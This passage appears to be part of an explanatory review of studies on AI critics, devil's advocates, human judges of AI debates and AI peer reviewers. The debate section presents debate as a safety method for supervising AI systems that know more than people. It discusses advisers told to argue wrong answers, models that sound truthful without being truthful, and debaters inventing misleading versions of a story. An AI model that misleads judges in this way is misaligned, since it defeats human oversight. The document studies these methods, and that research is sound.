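The interactive advocate helped mainly with defendants like those in RiskComp's training data (0.122 standard deviations, p = 0.069). For Black defendants with few previous offences, groups with an interactive advocate tended to accept fewer wrong recommendations, but the difference was not significant. The experiment had little chance of detecting a difference because each group judged only two of these defendants. The 28 groups with the interactive advocate against the AI saw about 35 wrong recommendations about them in total.

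The study's design also gave reason to expect little improvement on these cases. GPT-3.5 had the defendant's profile and RiskComp's prediction but no information about RiskComp's training data, so it objected to sound and biased predictions alike. The participants had no warning of the bias either. RiskComp got six of their eight practice cases right, and none of the eight involved a Black defendant with few previous offences.

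In one group, the static advocate did ask, "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" This was a good question, but nobody could answer it from a single profile. As with the shortlist of job applicants discussed earlier, the group needed overall figures, in this case RiskComp's record for defendants of each race. Chiang and colleagues suggest telling the advocate about the training data. It could then save its strongest objections for defendants least represented in that data, which would be more useful than making the group suspicious of every prediction.

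Higher accuracy would not necessarily have meant less bias. The study's measures count wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend the same as wrongly predicting that he won't. A group could make fewer mistakes overall while most of the defendants it wrongly predicted would reoffend were still Black.

### The most accurate groups rated themselves lowest

Groups with the interactive advocate against the AI had the highest accuracy, but their members gave their own performance the lowest rating, 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 in groups with the static advocate against the AI. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups with no advocate.

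These groups also wrote about 200 more words than those with no advocate, and the researchers suspect that so much argument caused discomfort. The low ratings could also have been realistic, since the task was hard and hearing objections to every prediction may give people a better sense of how uncertain the predictions are. Either way, a company that asked its staff which kind of review worked best might abandon the only version that had improved their decisions. In the 1986 experiment on human devil's advocates, the consensus groups were also more satisfied, although their recommendations were worse.

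Some participants lost patience with the advocate. It repeated arguments and asked about facts that were not in the profile, and one participant proposed to "Let the devil dance by its own". A more capable model might avoid these faults, so the irritation could be partly due to GPT-3.5. The participants were also anonymous strangers with no expertise in criminal justice. Colleagues who must keep working together might find constant objections harder to bear.

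### An advocate against the person's own answer

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, tested an AI devil's advocate on people working alone. They asked 140 participants to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Each participant chose a category and then received one of three kinds of help:

- A *recommender* gave the AI's answer and highlighted the words for and against it.
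- An *analyser* highlighted the words for and against every category and marked the two likeliest.
- A *devil's advocate* highlighted only the words that counted against the participant's choice and suggested another category to consider.

The AI was 90% accurate for half of the participants and 65% accurate for the others. In a pilot study, people working alone had scored about 80%.

With the weaker AI, people given the devil's advocate made fewer mistakes than people given the recommender on items the AI had got wrong, but more on items it had got right. Ma and colleagues conclude that the devil's advocate reduces over-reliance and increases under-reliance however good the AI is. The evidence is less strong for the accurate AI because it was wrong on only two of the 20 items, and because the devil's advocate significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the analyser but not compared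 with the recommender.

The devil's advocate never produced the best accuracy. The recommender did significantly better when the AI was accurate, and the analyser did significantly better when it was not. Participants were also reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate, whether or not the AI was accurate.

One likely reason for the poor accuracy is that the devil's advocate objected even when the AI agreed with the participant, so participants couldn't tell when the AI agreed with them. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 items, they will both be right on 72 and will choose the same wrong category on about one. An answer they agree on is almost certainly right, but this devil's advocate would object to all 73. If the critic also showed whether the AI agreed, people could ignore most of those objections.

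The experiment is only a rough guide to modern AI critics. The devil's advocate highlighted words instead of making arguments, and each of the six combinations of help and accuracy had just over 20 participants.

### Second opinions from other people

A critic can change how people use an AI's advice without giving reasons. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three preregistered experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's answers, which were right for 15 of the 20 reviews. Some also saw a one-word second opinion from a person who had judged the review without the AI.

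In the first experiment, with 428 people, the researchers varied how often the second opinions agreed with the AI. All three levels of agreement reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. When the second opinions usually agreed with the AI, participants accepted about 12 percentage points fewer of its wrong answers and rejected about 6 points more of its right ones.

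Because the AI had three times as many right answers as wrong ones, the second opinions would cause more mistakes than they prevented, about 0.9 compared with 0.6 over 20 reviews. By the break-even formula given earlier, they would be worth having at this error rate only if a missed error did more than about one and a half times as much harm as a false alarm.

Second opinions could reduce over-reliance even when they were often wrong, since someone who objects to nearly everything will object to most of the AI's mistakes. The people who disagreed with the AI most often were right only about 42% of the time, worse than chance, but their opinions reduced over-reliance more than those of people who usually agreed with it and were right about 72% of the time.

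Participants also became warier of the AI when the second opinion supported it. They followed the AI no more often than people who saw no second opinion did, and they followed it less often when the AI and the second opinion were both wrong. Lu and colleagues suggest that people used disagreements to judge how good the AI was in general, without working out who was right about each review.

Participants' short completion times support this explanation. The median participant finished the first experiment in 176 seconds, but the 20 reviews were at least 280 words each. Reading them all in that time would have meant reading about 1,900 words a minute, so most participants can't have read them properly. The experiment therefore shows how people combine two pieces of advice when they hardly look at the evidence. Careful reviewers might use a second opinion better, because they could go back to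 the text to settle a disagreement.

The second experiment, with 516 people, presented the same opinions as coming from either another person or another AI. The label made no significant difference. Second opinions significantly reduced accuracy in two of the four groups that received them.

### Asking for an objection only when in doubt

In their third experiment, with 336 people, Lu and colleagues showed the second opinion only to participants who clicked a button. For participants as a whole, having the button increased under-reliance and did not significantly reduce over-reliance, even though showing the opinion only on request should prevent many of the false alarms if people ask for help mainly when the AI is wrong.

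Only about a third of the people with the second-opinion button ever used it. The 31 users whose second opinions mostly agreed with the AI accepted 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people without the button, and did not reject significantly more of its right ones. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under-reliance rose again among the 44 users whose second opinions mostly disagreed with the AI.

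The results for the 31 users are the most hopeful in the study, but these users chose to ask for a second opinion, and people who do that may be more careful to begin with. They also weren't very good at knowing when they needed one, asking for it on 51% of the reviews the AI had got wrong and 47% of those it had got right.

### Counterarguments from newer models

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance by showing counterarguments only to people who trusted the AI highly. Each participant answered 30 questions with advice from a simulated AI. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. After each question, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

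Trust strongly affected how doctors used the AI's advice. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher. An objection shown to every doctor would reach those who trusted the AI too little as well as those who trusted it too much.

The researchers used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to write one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. Some participants saw these reasons every time, some only when they had rated their trust above 8, and others never. Showing the reasons only at high trust reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%, depending on the task. Over-reliance and under-reliance combined fell by 19% to 36%, so under-reliance must also have fallen in at least one task.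 Showing the reasons every time helped less, and when the AI was overconfident, trusting participants did worse than if they had seen no reasons.

This result is better than a change in criterion alone would produce, but it covers only questions where the participant had first disagreed with the AI. Reviewers also need to catch errors they share with the AI, and a counterargument might work differently when it contradicts both. The groups were also small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each.

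The arguments may not explain all of the benefit. In a separate experiment on the science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason made trusting participants wait ten seconds before giving a final answer, and this also reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. A pause is easier to add than a counterargument and can't mislead anyone with a plausible objection to a correct answer. Both methods would be hard to automate, because the researchers could not reliably infer people's trust from their behaviour and had to keep asking them about it.

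Other recent studies give less reason to expect the trade-off to disappear. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) showed people advice from several AI models at once, and a single dissenting model reduced the pressure to follow the others. But when relying on the models was useful, people relied on them more if they were unanimous, so dissent probably discouraged some good changes of mind along with the bad ones. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding an AI model's written analysis to another AI's predictions about income or reoffending did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, although those analyses were not assigned to oppose the prediction.

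*It makes you think* (2025) tested "provocations", short AI-written criticisms of an AI's suggestions, on 24 people drawing up shortlists. The provocations led participants to think more critically about the task, but the study did not measure whether the shortlists improved.

Newer group experiments have also focused on how members feel. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied 24 groups, each with three senior members and one junior member who disagreed with them. An AI model that raised its own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and made participants more satisfied, unlike the interactive advocate in Chiang's experiment. One possible reason is that it spoke only once every eight messages, asked questions and avoided repeating itself, while Chiang's advocate could challenge every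 message it disagreed with.

Lee and colleagues also tried letting the junior member send objections privately to the AI model, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The junior members took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. So a junior analyst who doubts an AI report that her managers like may find it easier to speak up after an AI model has raised its own doubts than to have it pass on hers. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant said of a similar devil's advocate, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But another participant in that study ignored the AI model more and more as the discussion went on.

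## Human judges who hear AI models argue both sides

In a debate, two AI models or two people argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. Each answer therefore has a defender, unlike in the devil's advocate reviews in the previous section. Safety researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, hoping that it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

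### How a debate works

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used difficult questions about science-fiction stories in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Two debaters read the story, but the judge never saw it. In an invented example, the question is why a pilot abandons her cargo on a moon. Debater A has to argue that her engine was failing, and debater B that she had found out the cargo was stolen.

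1. The judge reads the question and both answers, and says how likely each one is. With no story to go on, most judges say about 50%.
2. The debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's. A quotes a line in which a warning light comes on. B quotes a line in which the pilot finds another company's name on the crates.
3. The debaters take turns to reply. B points out that A left out the next line, in which the pilot taps the light and it goes off.
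4. After each round, the judge can ask questions and revises the two probabilities. The judge then either ends the debate or gives up a few points to hear another round.

Each turn can contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlights genuine quotations, so the judge knows those words are in the story, but a debater can still choose quotations that mislead.

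Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. They assigned the adviser the right or the wrong answer with equal chance and allowed twice as much text per turn as in debate. If the adviser has to argue for engine failure, the judge must ask the right question to learn that the light went off.

### Debate compared with a single adviser

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. They completed 250 sessions with human debaters or advisers and 163 with GPT-4 in those roles. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* but had GPT-4-Turbo argue both sides. The model drafted each argument 16 times, and the researchers used the draft that an AI model rated most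 persuasive. Twenty-one human judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

Two later experiments used real-world facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue about COVID-19 claims and gave it research to cite. Their 68 judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue about science and technology. In the main comparison, 92 people each judged one debate and 80 each judged one consultancy.

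| Experiment | Evidence shown to the judge | Accuracy without help | After debate | After one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations | About 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Verified quotations | About 50% | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Citations to research | 63% (debate), 61% (adviser) | 70% | 60% |
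| Carro and colleagues | Only the arguments | 41% (debate), 51% (adviser) | 58% | 49% |

Michael and colleagues estimate that the best possible score on the story questions was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or faulty. Judges of human debates came within nine points of that score, even though they saw only 3.5% of the story on average.

Khan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that debate helps judges more than a single adviser does. The difference was clear when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and less clear when they could ask questions during the exchange (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make judges of debates more accurate, so a busy manager might lose little by reading a finished debate instead of taking part in it.

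The other two results favouring debate with human or newer AI debaters need more caution. Michael and colleagues found an advantage for debate between humans that was only just significant (p = 0.04), and they introduced consultancy months after the debates began, so the two sets of sessions differed in more than the method. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose significantly after a debate, but the debate group had started below chance. With so few judges, its final accuracy of 58% is not reliably better than guessing, and the nine-point lead over the single adviser could easily be due to chance.

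### Why an opponent can help

Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies with human advisers where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of their mistaken consultancies. An adviser could quote only the lines that fitted the wrong answer, so the judge couldn't tell whether contrary evidence didn't exist or the adviser was hiding it.

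Recchia's participants were in a similar position when their online research turned up nothing against GPT-4's answer. An opponent who has read the whole story and wants to win is much more likely to find a flaw than a layperson with a search engine, so when that opponent raises no objection, it is better evidence that there is no flaw.

The opponent also makes the judge's job easier. The judge would have to read the story to find the line about the warning light, but once B has quoted it, the judge only has to understand it. The links to the case file helped the law students in the debt-collection study in the same way.

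How much a debate helps the judge depends on how well the models argue. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, poorly chosen quotations from the debater with the right answer contributed to 67% of the debates that judges got wrong. Weak debating probably also explains why GPT-4 helped judges no more in debates than as a single adviser in 2023. In those debates, 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for human debaters.

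Judges also made avoidable mistakes. In a quarter of the human debates they judged wrongly, they had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first and after any time the judge changes their mind.

The human debates are also some of the best evidence on adversarial review by people. A debater assigned to oppose a wrong answer did much the same job as an analyst who attacks an AI's report and presents its faults to a board. A debater assigned to oppose a right answer attacked sound work, as adversarial reviewers sometimes do. The judges still chose correctly 84% of the time, so people can often tell a good objection from a bad one if both sides have to quote their evidence. But these judges also heard a skilled defence of the answer being attacked, which a board wouldn't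 hear if only the critic spoke.

### Judges who already have a view

The judges in the story experiments started out neutral, but a manager who reads an AI's report often already has an opinion. Rahman and colleagues therefore recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. After debates, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 71% and 69%. Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate with debate than with the single adviser, while sceptics were only 5 points more accurate, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.2).

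Sceptical judges weren't necessarily wrong about the claims in the experiment. Their first answers were correct 62% of the time, compared with 64% for the mainstream judges in the debates. Following the judges whose first answer was wrong is a better test of whether debate corrects mistakes. The table shows how those judges did, using percentages calculated from the two papers' results.

| | After debate | After one adviser |
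|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges | | |
| Wrong first answers that became right | 43% | 42% |
| Right first answers that became wrong | 13% | 36% |
| Carro and colleagues, all judges | | |
| Wrong first answers that became right | 35% | 41% |
| Right first answers that became wrong | 11% | 44% |

Debate did not clearly correct more mistakes than a single adviser did in either case. Its advantage came from judges who started with the correct answer and kept it. In a debate, one side always defended that answer, but when a single adviser in Rahman and colleagues' experiment argued against it, the judge gave it up about half the time.

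In a study by Carro and colleagues, judges who began with a false general belief became more accurate in the debate group but not in the adviser group. The researchers first asked people about a broad topic, for example whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The debate then dealt with a narrower question, such as American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. Among the 45 people in the debate group who began with the wrong general belief, accuracy on the narrower question rose from 20% to 44%. Among the 32 in the adviser group, it fell from 38% to 34%.

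The rise from 20% to 44% is encouraging, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and 44% is still below the 50% expected by chance. The figure would also have risen towards 50% if people had become unsure and guessed. Debate may therefore have weakened false beliefs without teaching many people the truth. For a reviewer with a strong bias, that would be useful only if the doubt led to further checking.

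### An adviser who is usually right

The main objection to these experiments is that they compare debate with an adviser who is wrong half the time, which makes debate's advantage easy to achieve. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the evidence for this advantage comes from experiments with this kind of adviser. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not have chosen can artificially weaken the single adviser, and describes open consultancy as a cleaner comparison.

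In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges chose correctly 84% of the time when the single adviser was right and 37% of the time when the adviser was wrong. If the adviser had been right on 75% of the claims and these rates had stayed the same, judges would have scored about 72%, slightly more than the 70% they scored after debates. If the adviser had been right on 90%, they would have scored about 79%. Judges would have scored higher in both cases, 75% and 90%, by accepting every answer the adviser gave.

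Carro and colleagues' experiment has the same weakness in a more extreme form. Before seeing any debate, the AI models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers had picked as weaker than the debating model, chose the right statement 85% and 93% of the time. Human judges chose it 58% of the time after a debate, so they would have scored far higher by copying either model's answer. The facts were public, which helped the models, and debate may help more on questions that AI models often get wrong.

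It makes sense for the adviser to be wrong so often, because a model that is right 95% of the time makes few mistakes, and an experiment would need a great many questions to find out how people handle them. Michael and colleagues present their adviser as a worst case, representing a system that has learned to sound truthful without being truthful. But a model told to lie may not be a good stand-in for one that is mistaken. Judges caught GPT-4 87% of the time when it had to argue for a wrong answer, but believed it only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. A model that has made an ordinary mistake may argue for it much more smoothly.

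Debate compares better with a single adviser if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose one side of a debate argues for the AI's own answer, and judges are right 70% of the time whether that answer is right or wrong. They would reject 70% of the AI's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. With a single adviser, Rahman and colleagues' judges rejected 37% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones. If both mistakes do equal harm, the break-even formula given earlier shows that debate is better when more than about 30% of the AI's answers are wrong. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a false alarm, that threshold falls to about 8%.

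On the same assumption, the judges' sensitivity was about 1.05 with debate and 0.67 with a single adviser. Debate therefore seems to have made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which few of the methods in the earlier sections did. In theory, a judge with a sensitivity of 1.05 who weighed everything perfectly would score about 78%, beating a model that is right 75% of the time. She would need to know which answer the model preferred and how reliable it was, and overrule it only when the case against it was strong.

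Recchia and colleagues warn that people who know, or can guess, what an AI model has concluded may lean towards that conclusion before the debate begins. This could affect people reviewing an AI's report, because they know what it recommends. The judges in these experiments did not know which answer the model would have chosen.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges and one of the most advanced models as the adviser in which any method of supervision had beaten open consultancy. Later work does not seem to include one. Carro and colleagues used human judges and an advanced model, but they assigned the adviser's answer instead of letting it choose. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses open consultancy as a baseline, but its judges are AI models. To fill this gap, researchers could take a model's own answers, including the wrong ones, and show some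 people only the model's case for each answer and others a debate between that answer and the best alternative. They could then compare both groups' scores with the score from accepting every answer.

Such an experiment would also have to deal with cases where the AI's answer and the alternative are both wrong, which could happen in ordinary use. The existing experiments avoid this problem because the researchers knew the right answer and always gave it to one of the debaters. Outside an experiment, a debate about whether to sell cargo bikes in Spain might never mention that the company should rent them out instead.

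### When the judge cannot check the arguments

Judges could also side with the more skilled debater even when the other has the better answer. Khan and colleagues tested this with AI judges by varying how persuasive their models were. Judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, because the models improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. In a smaller test of debate, human judges showed a similar pattern and were less accurate with two less persuasive models than with GPT-4-Turbo.

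Those debates included verified quotations, which the researchers found mattered a great deal. AI judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. Fluent prose helped the side with the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues explain that without quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was true, and a judge who had never read the story couldn't tell.

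Carro and colleagues' judges were closer to that situation. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side said that the passenger jet Concorde had entered service in 1976, so an American ban had restricted a real market. The other side replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who hadn't heard of Concorde had to choose between two confident claims, because the researchers had told participants not to look anything up. This may partly explain why accuracy was only 58%, compared with 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment, although the questions and the judges also differed.

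More judges can help if their mistakes are unrelated, but voting does little to correct an error that most of them share. Khan and colleagues combined several people's judgments of the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, and raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Carro and colleagues grouped their judges into threes after the experiment and counted each group's majority vote. The groups were right 63% of the time after the debate, up from 43% before it, but groups in which most members had begun with the wrong general belief reached only 42%.

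Letting judges talk to each other did not help either. In a separate part of the experiment, small groups read the debate and then discussed the question for up to ten minutes, with no new material to consult. Their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

A company that has two AI models debate a report would therefore do best to choose questions that a document can settle, such as which countries the market-size figure covers. If the models instead debate how many Spaniards will want a cargo bike in 2030, the board may believe whichever model writes better.

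## Human reviewers, AI critics and the two together

A company can use a single AI critic instead of staging a debate. The critic is a model that reads another model's output and lists its faults, and a person decides what to do about them. It should object only where something is wrong, unlike the AI devil's advocates in the group experiments, which opposed a prediction whether or not it was right. OpenAI trained a critic in 2024 to help people check code. It found more bugs than they did, but it also invented some. General-purpose models have since become much better at finding errors, so the person's job is increasingly to decide which of the models' objections are sound.

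### A critic trained on planted bugs

OpenAI pays contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers and uses the ratings to train the model. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, expected the model's mistakes to become too subtle for these contractors to notice. They therefore trained a critic called CriticGPT, built on a GPT-4 model, to point out faults in code that ChatGPT had written. Most of the training data came from this procedure:

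1. A contractor edited ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing the code.
2. The contractor checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which kept the bugs from being too easy.
3. The contractor rated three AI critiques of the altered code, along with their own description of the bug.
4. The researchers trained a second model to predict the ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this second model scored highly.

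The planted bug gave contractors a known error to check each critique against. Contractors agreed with each other less about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

The researchers then compared critiques written by contractors, by CriticGPT and by the two together. The contractors had a median of five years' experience programming in Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique and could run the code. When working with CriticGPT, a contractor started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Other contractors rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

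| | People alone | CriticGPT alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs caught | Fewest | Many more | About as many as CriticGPT |
| Critiques that covered every serious problem | Fewest | Many more | About as many as CriticGPT |
| Invented problems and trivial complaints | Fewest | Most | In between |

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human reviewers' critiques in 63% of comparisons on code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, and in more than 80% on code with planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think the human reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. The reviewers also sometimes didn't know a particular programming library, and some of the bugs were very hard to find.

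A reviewer who makes more comments catches more bugs but also raises more false and trivial objections. When the researchers made CriticGPT's critiques longer or shorter, the bugs caught and the bad objections rose or fell together, much as they would with a change of criterion. At a given rate of invented problems and trivial complaints, contractors working with CriticGPT covered more of the serious problems than CriticGPT did alone at any length. The contractors were therefore adding some discernment of their own.

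Contractors paired with CriticGPT often deleted its objections and seldom added new ones, which explains why the pairs found no more problems than CriticGPT did alone.

These results come from short pieces of code, and every piece in the main tests had a known bug. The study can therefore show how often a critique of faulty code included an invented problem, but not how often each kind of reviewer would reject correct code.

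### The same papers, 18 years later

Scientific journals have used expert reviewers for much longer, and researchers have tested those reviewers in a similar way. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial at the medical journal *BMJ* in which researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers and randomly assigned 607 reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

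In 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California gave the same papers to 15 AI models. The team published the results as a preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, and the Polish news site Geekweek reported them. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the planted errors, GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and the weakest model found more than half. The preprint gives 27% for the human reviewers, slightly below the 29% to 33% that Schroter and colleagues' averages imply for major errors.

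The models might have memorized the old papers during training, so the researchers also planted errors in 58 clinical trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. The models had no internet access to look up the originals. The best result was 99%, so memorization is unlikely to explain the models' success.

The models also reported faults in 14% to 29% of unaltered controls. Some of those objections may have been right, since published papers contain real errors. The most common objection was that a paper's results did not support its conclusions strongly enough, which is often a matter of judgment. The false-alarm rate could therefore be lower, but experts would have to check each objection to find out.

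Clinical trials are also unusually easy to check, because a model can compare what the researchers did with the strict rules they were supposed to follow. A report on whether to sell cargo bikes in Spain has no similar standard.

### Reviewers who stop after one serious flaw

The comparison with people may also be unfair because nobody had told the human reviewers to list every error, as the preprint acknowledges. Many may have stopped once they found one that justified rejecting the paper. A reviewer who discovers that a trial assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, for example, already knows what to tell the editor and may see no point in listing eight more problems. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Science* that the gap is a little unfair because a language model won't stop looking.

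But stopping early can't explain the whole gap. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had apparently found nothing they considered fatal, so they had less reason to stop. Yet Schroter and colleagues report that these reviewers found fewer errors than those who recommended rejection. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased assignment of patients, compared with over 60% of the other group. In an earlier trial described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 221 reviewers found an average of two of eight planted weaknesses, and the 16% who found none can't have stopped because they had already found one.

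The caution still matters for adversarial review, because a reviewer told to "find what is wrong" is not told how much to find. A company that wants a complete list of errors has to ask for one. Suppose a reviewer discovers that the cargo-bike report's market-size figure covers all of Europe. That is enough if the board will now drop the plan, but if someone will correct the figure and send the report back, any errors he did not look for will still be there.

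A small change to the prompt can make a large difference to how many errors AI reviewers catch. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and gave the papers to two older models. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when the prompt included one extra sentence telling them to verify the paper. This is close to the missing test of adversarial review, but with AI reviewers instead of people. The percentages cover only the errors caught, so they don't show whether the extra sentence led to more false objections.

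*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested earlier models on 91 real errors in 83 published papers, all serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. No model scored above about 21%, which is a reason not to treat 96% as typical of AI critics. The newest models would probably do much better, but real errors may also be harder to find than the ones researchers plant.

### What AI critics overlook

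AI critics have particular trouble noticing missing information. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all the errors in his first set, so he made them subtler, partly by deleting information. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The other seven were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that its authors had reported every measure they took, along with details of the plan they had registered in advance. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many measures and reported only those that worked.

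A person might notice such gaps more easily with a list of what a paper should contain, like the checklist the law students used for debt-collection cases. But nobody gave Litvak's papers to human reviewers, so his study does not show whether people would have caught the seven omissions.

Litvak did not measure false objections either. In one setting, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors. With less reasoning, it made 704 comments and caught 66. The other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, repeated each other or been wrong. Systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, so the ranking partly reflects how readily they object.

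The scores are approximate, because an AI model matched comments to the planted errors and Litvak checked only some of its results. A difference of a few errors between two systems is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Another benchmark shows that critics can improve when they have to look things up. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested twelve systems on 357 errors planted in 30 recent papers. The researchers' own system, which had to retrieve the cited papers, caught far more citation errors than any other. Sofia gained a similar advantage by opening the court's decision, since a critic that sees only a sentence and its citation can't check whether the source supports the sentence.

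### Deciding which objections are sound

In Litvak's study, GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a paper and made about 51 comments on each. An experiment with real reviews shows that checking such comments takes much longer than producing them.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists in the relevant fields to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and three AI models. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, important and backed by enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

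| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated person | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated person | 79% | 36% |

The AI models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2 had a statistically significant lead in the last column. The researchers limited each model to five criticisms per paper, while people averaged almost nine, so the models may have left out weaker objections that would have lowered their scores.

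The scientists spent 469 hours on the work, or about seven minutes per judgment. At that rate, one of them would need about six hours to check GPT-5.5's 51 comments on a single psychology paper.

Even experts often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. Two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms and agreed on whether each was correct 86% of the time. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because both usually judged criticisms to be correct. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both scientists rejected criticisms equally often, these figures imply that each rejected about 11% of them, and that when one rejected a criticism, the other also did so only a little over a third of the time.

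Part of the disagreement may have been about wording, because the scientists had to mark a criticism as incorrect if its main point was unclear. The measure also gives low scores for agreement when nearly all the answers are the same, and Kim and colleagues prefer another one, which gives 0.82. But a reviewer deciding which of an AI critic's objections to dismiss needs to recognise the few wrong ones, and the experts agreed least on those.

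The models' false criticisms often came from misunderstanding a specialised field's methods, losing track of material in long papers or exaggerating minor issues. A person can settle some of these quickly. If an AI critic flags the cargo-bike report's growth forecast as unsourced, the analyst only has to find the source in an appendix. But she may not know enough about the bicycle industry to judge whether the forecasting method is normal there.

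### Signs that can mislead a reviewer

When a reviewer has too many objections to check, agreement among AI critics is not good evidence that an objection is right, because the critics may share a mistake. In the study of Nature-family papers, two AI reviewers raised the same criticism about six times as often as two people did. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose shared errors left it with the equivalent of about two independent votes. Pooling critics, as Litvak did, can still find more errors.

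An AI model's objection also shouldn't be dismissed just because no human reviewer raised it. About a quarter of the AI models' criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, compared with 84% of those the human reviewers had also raised, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

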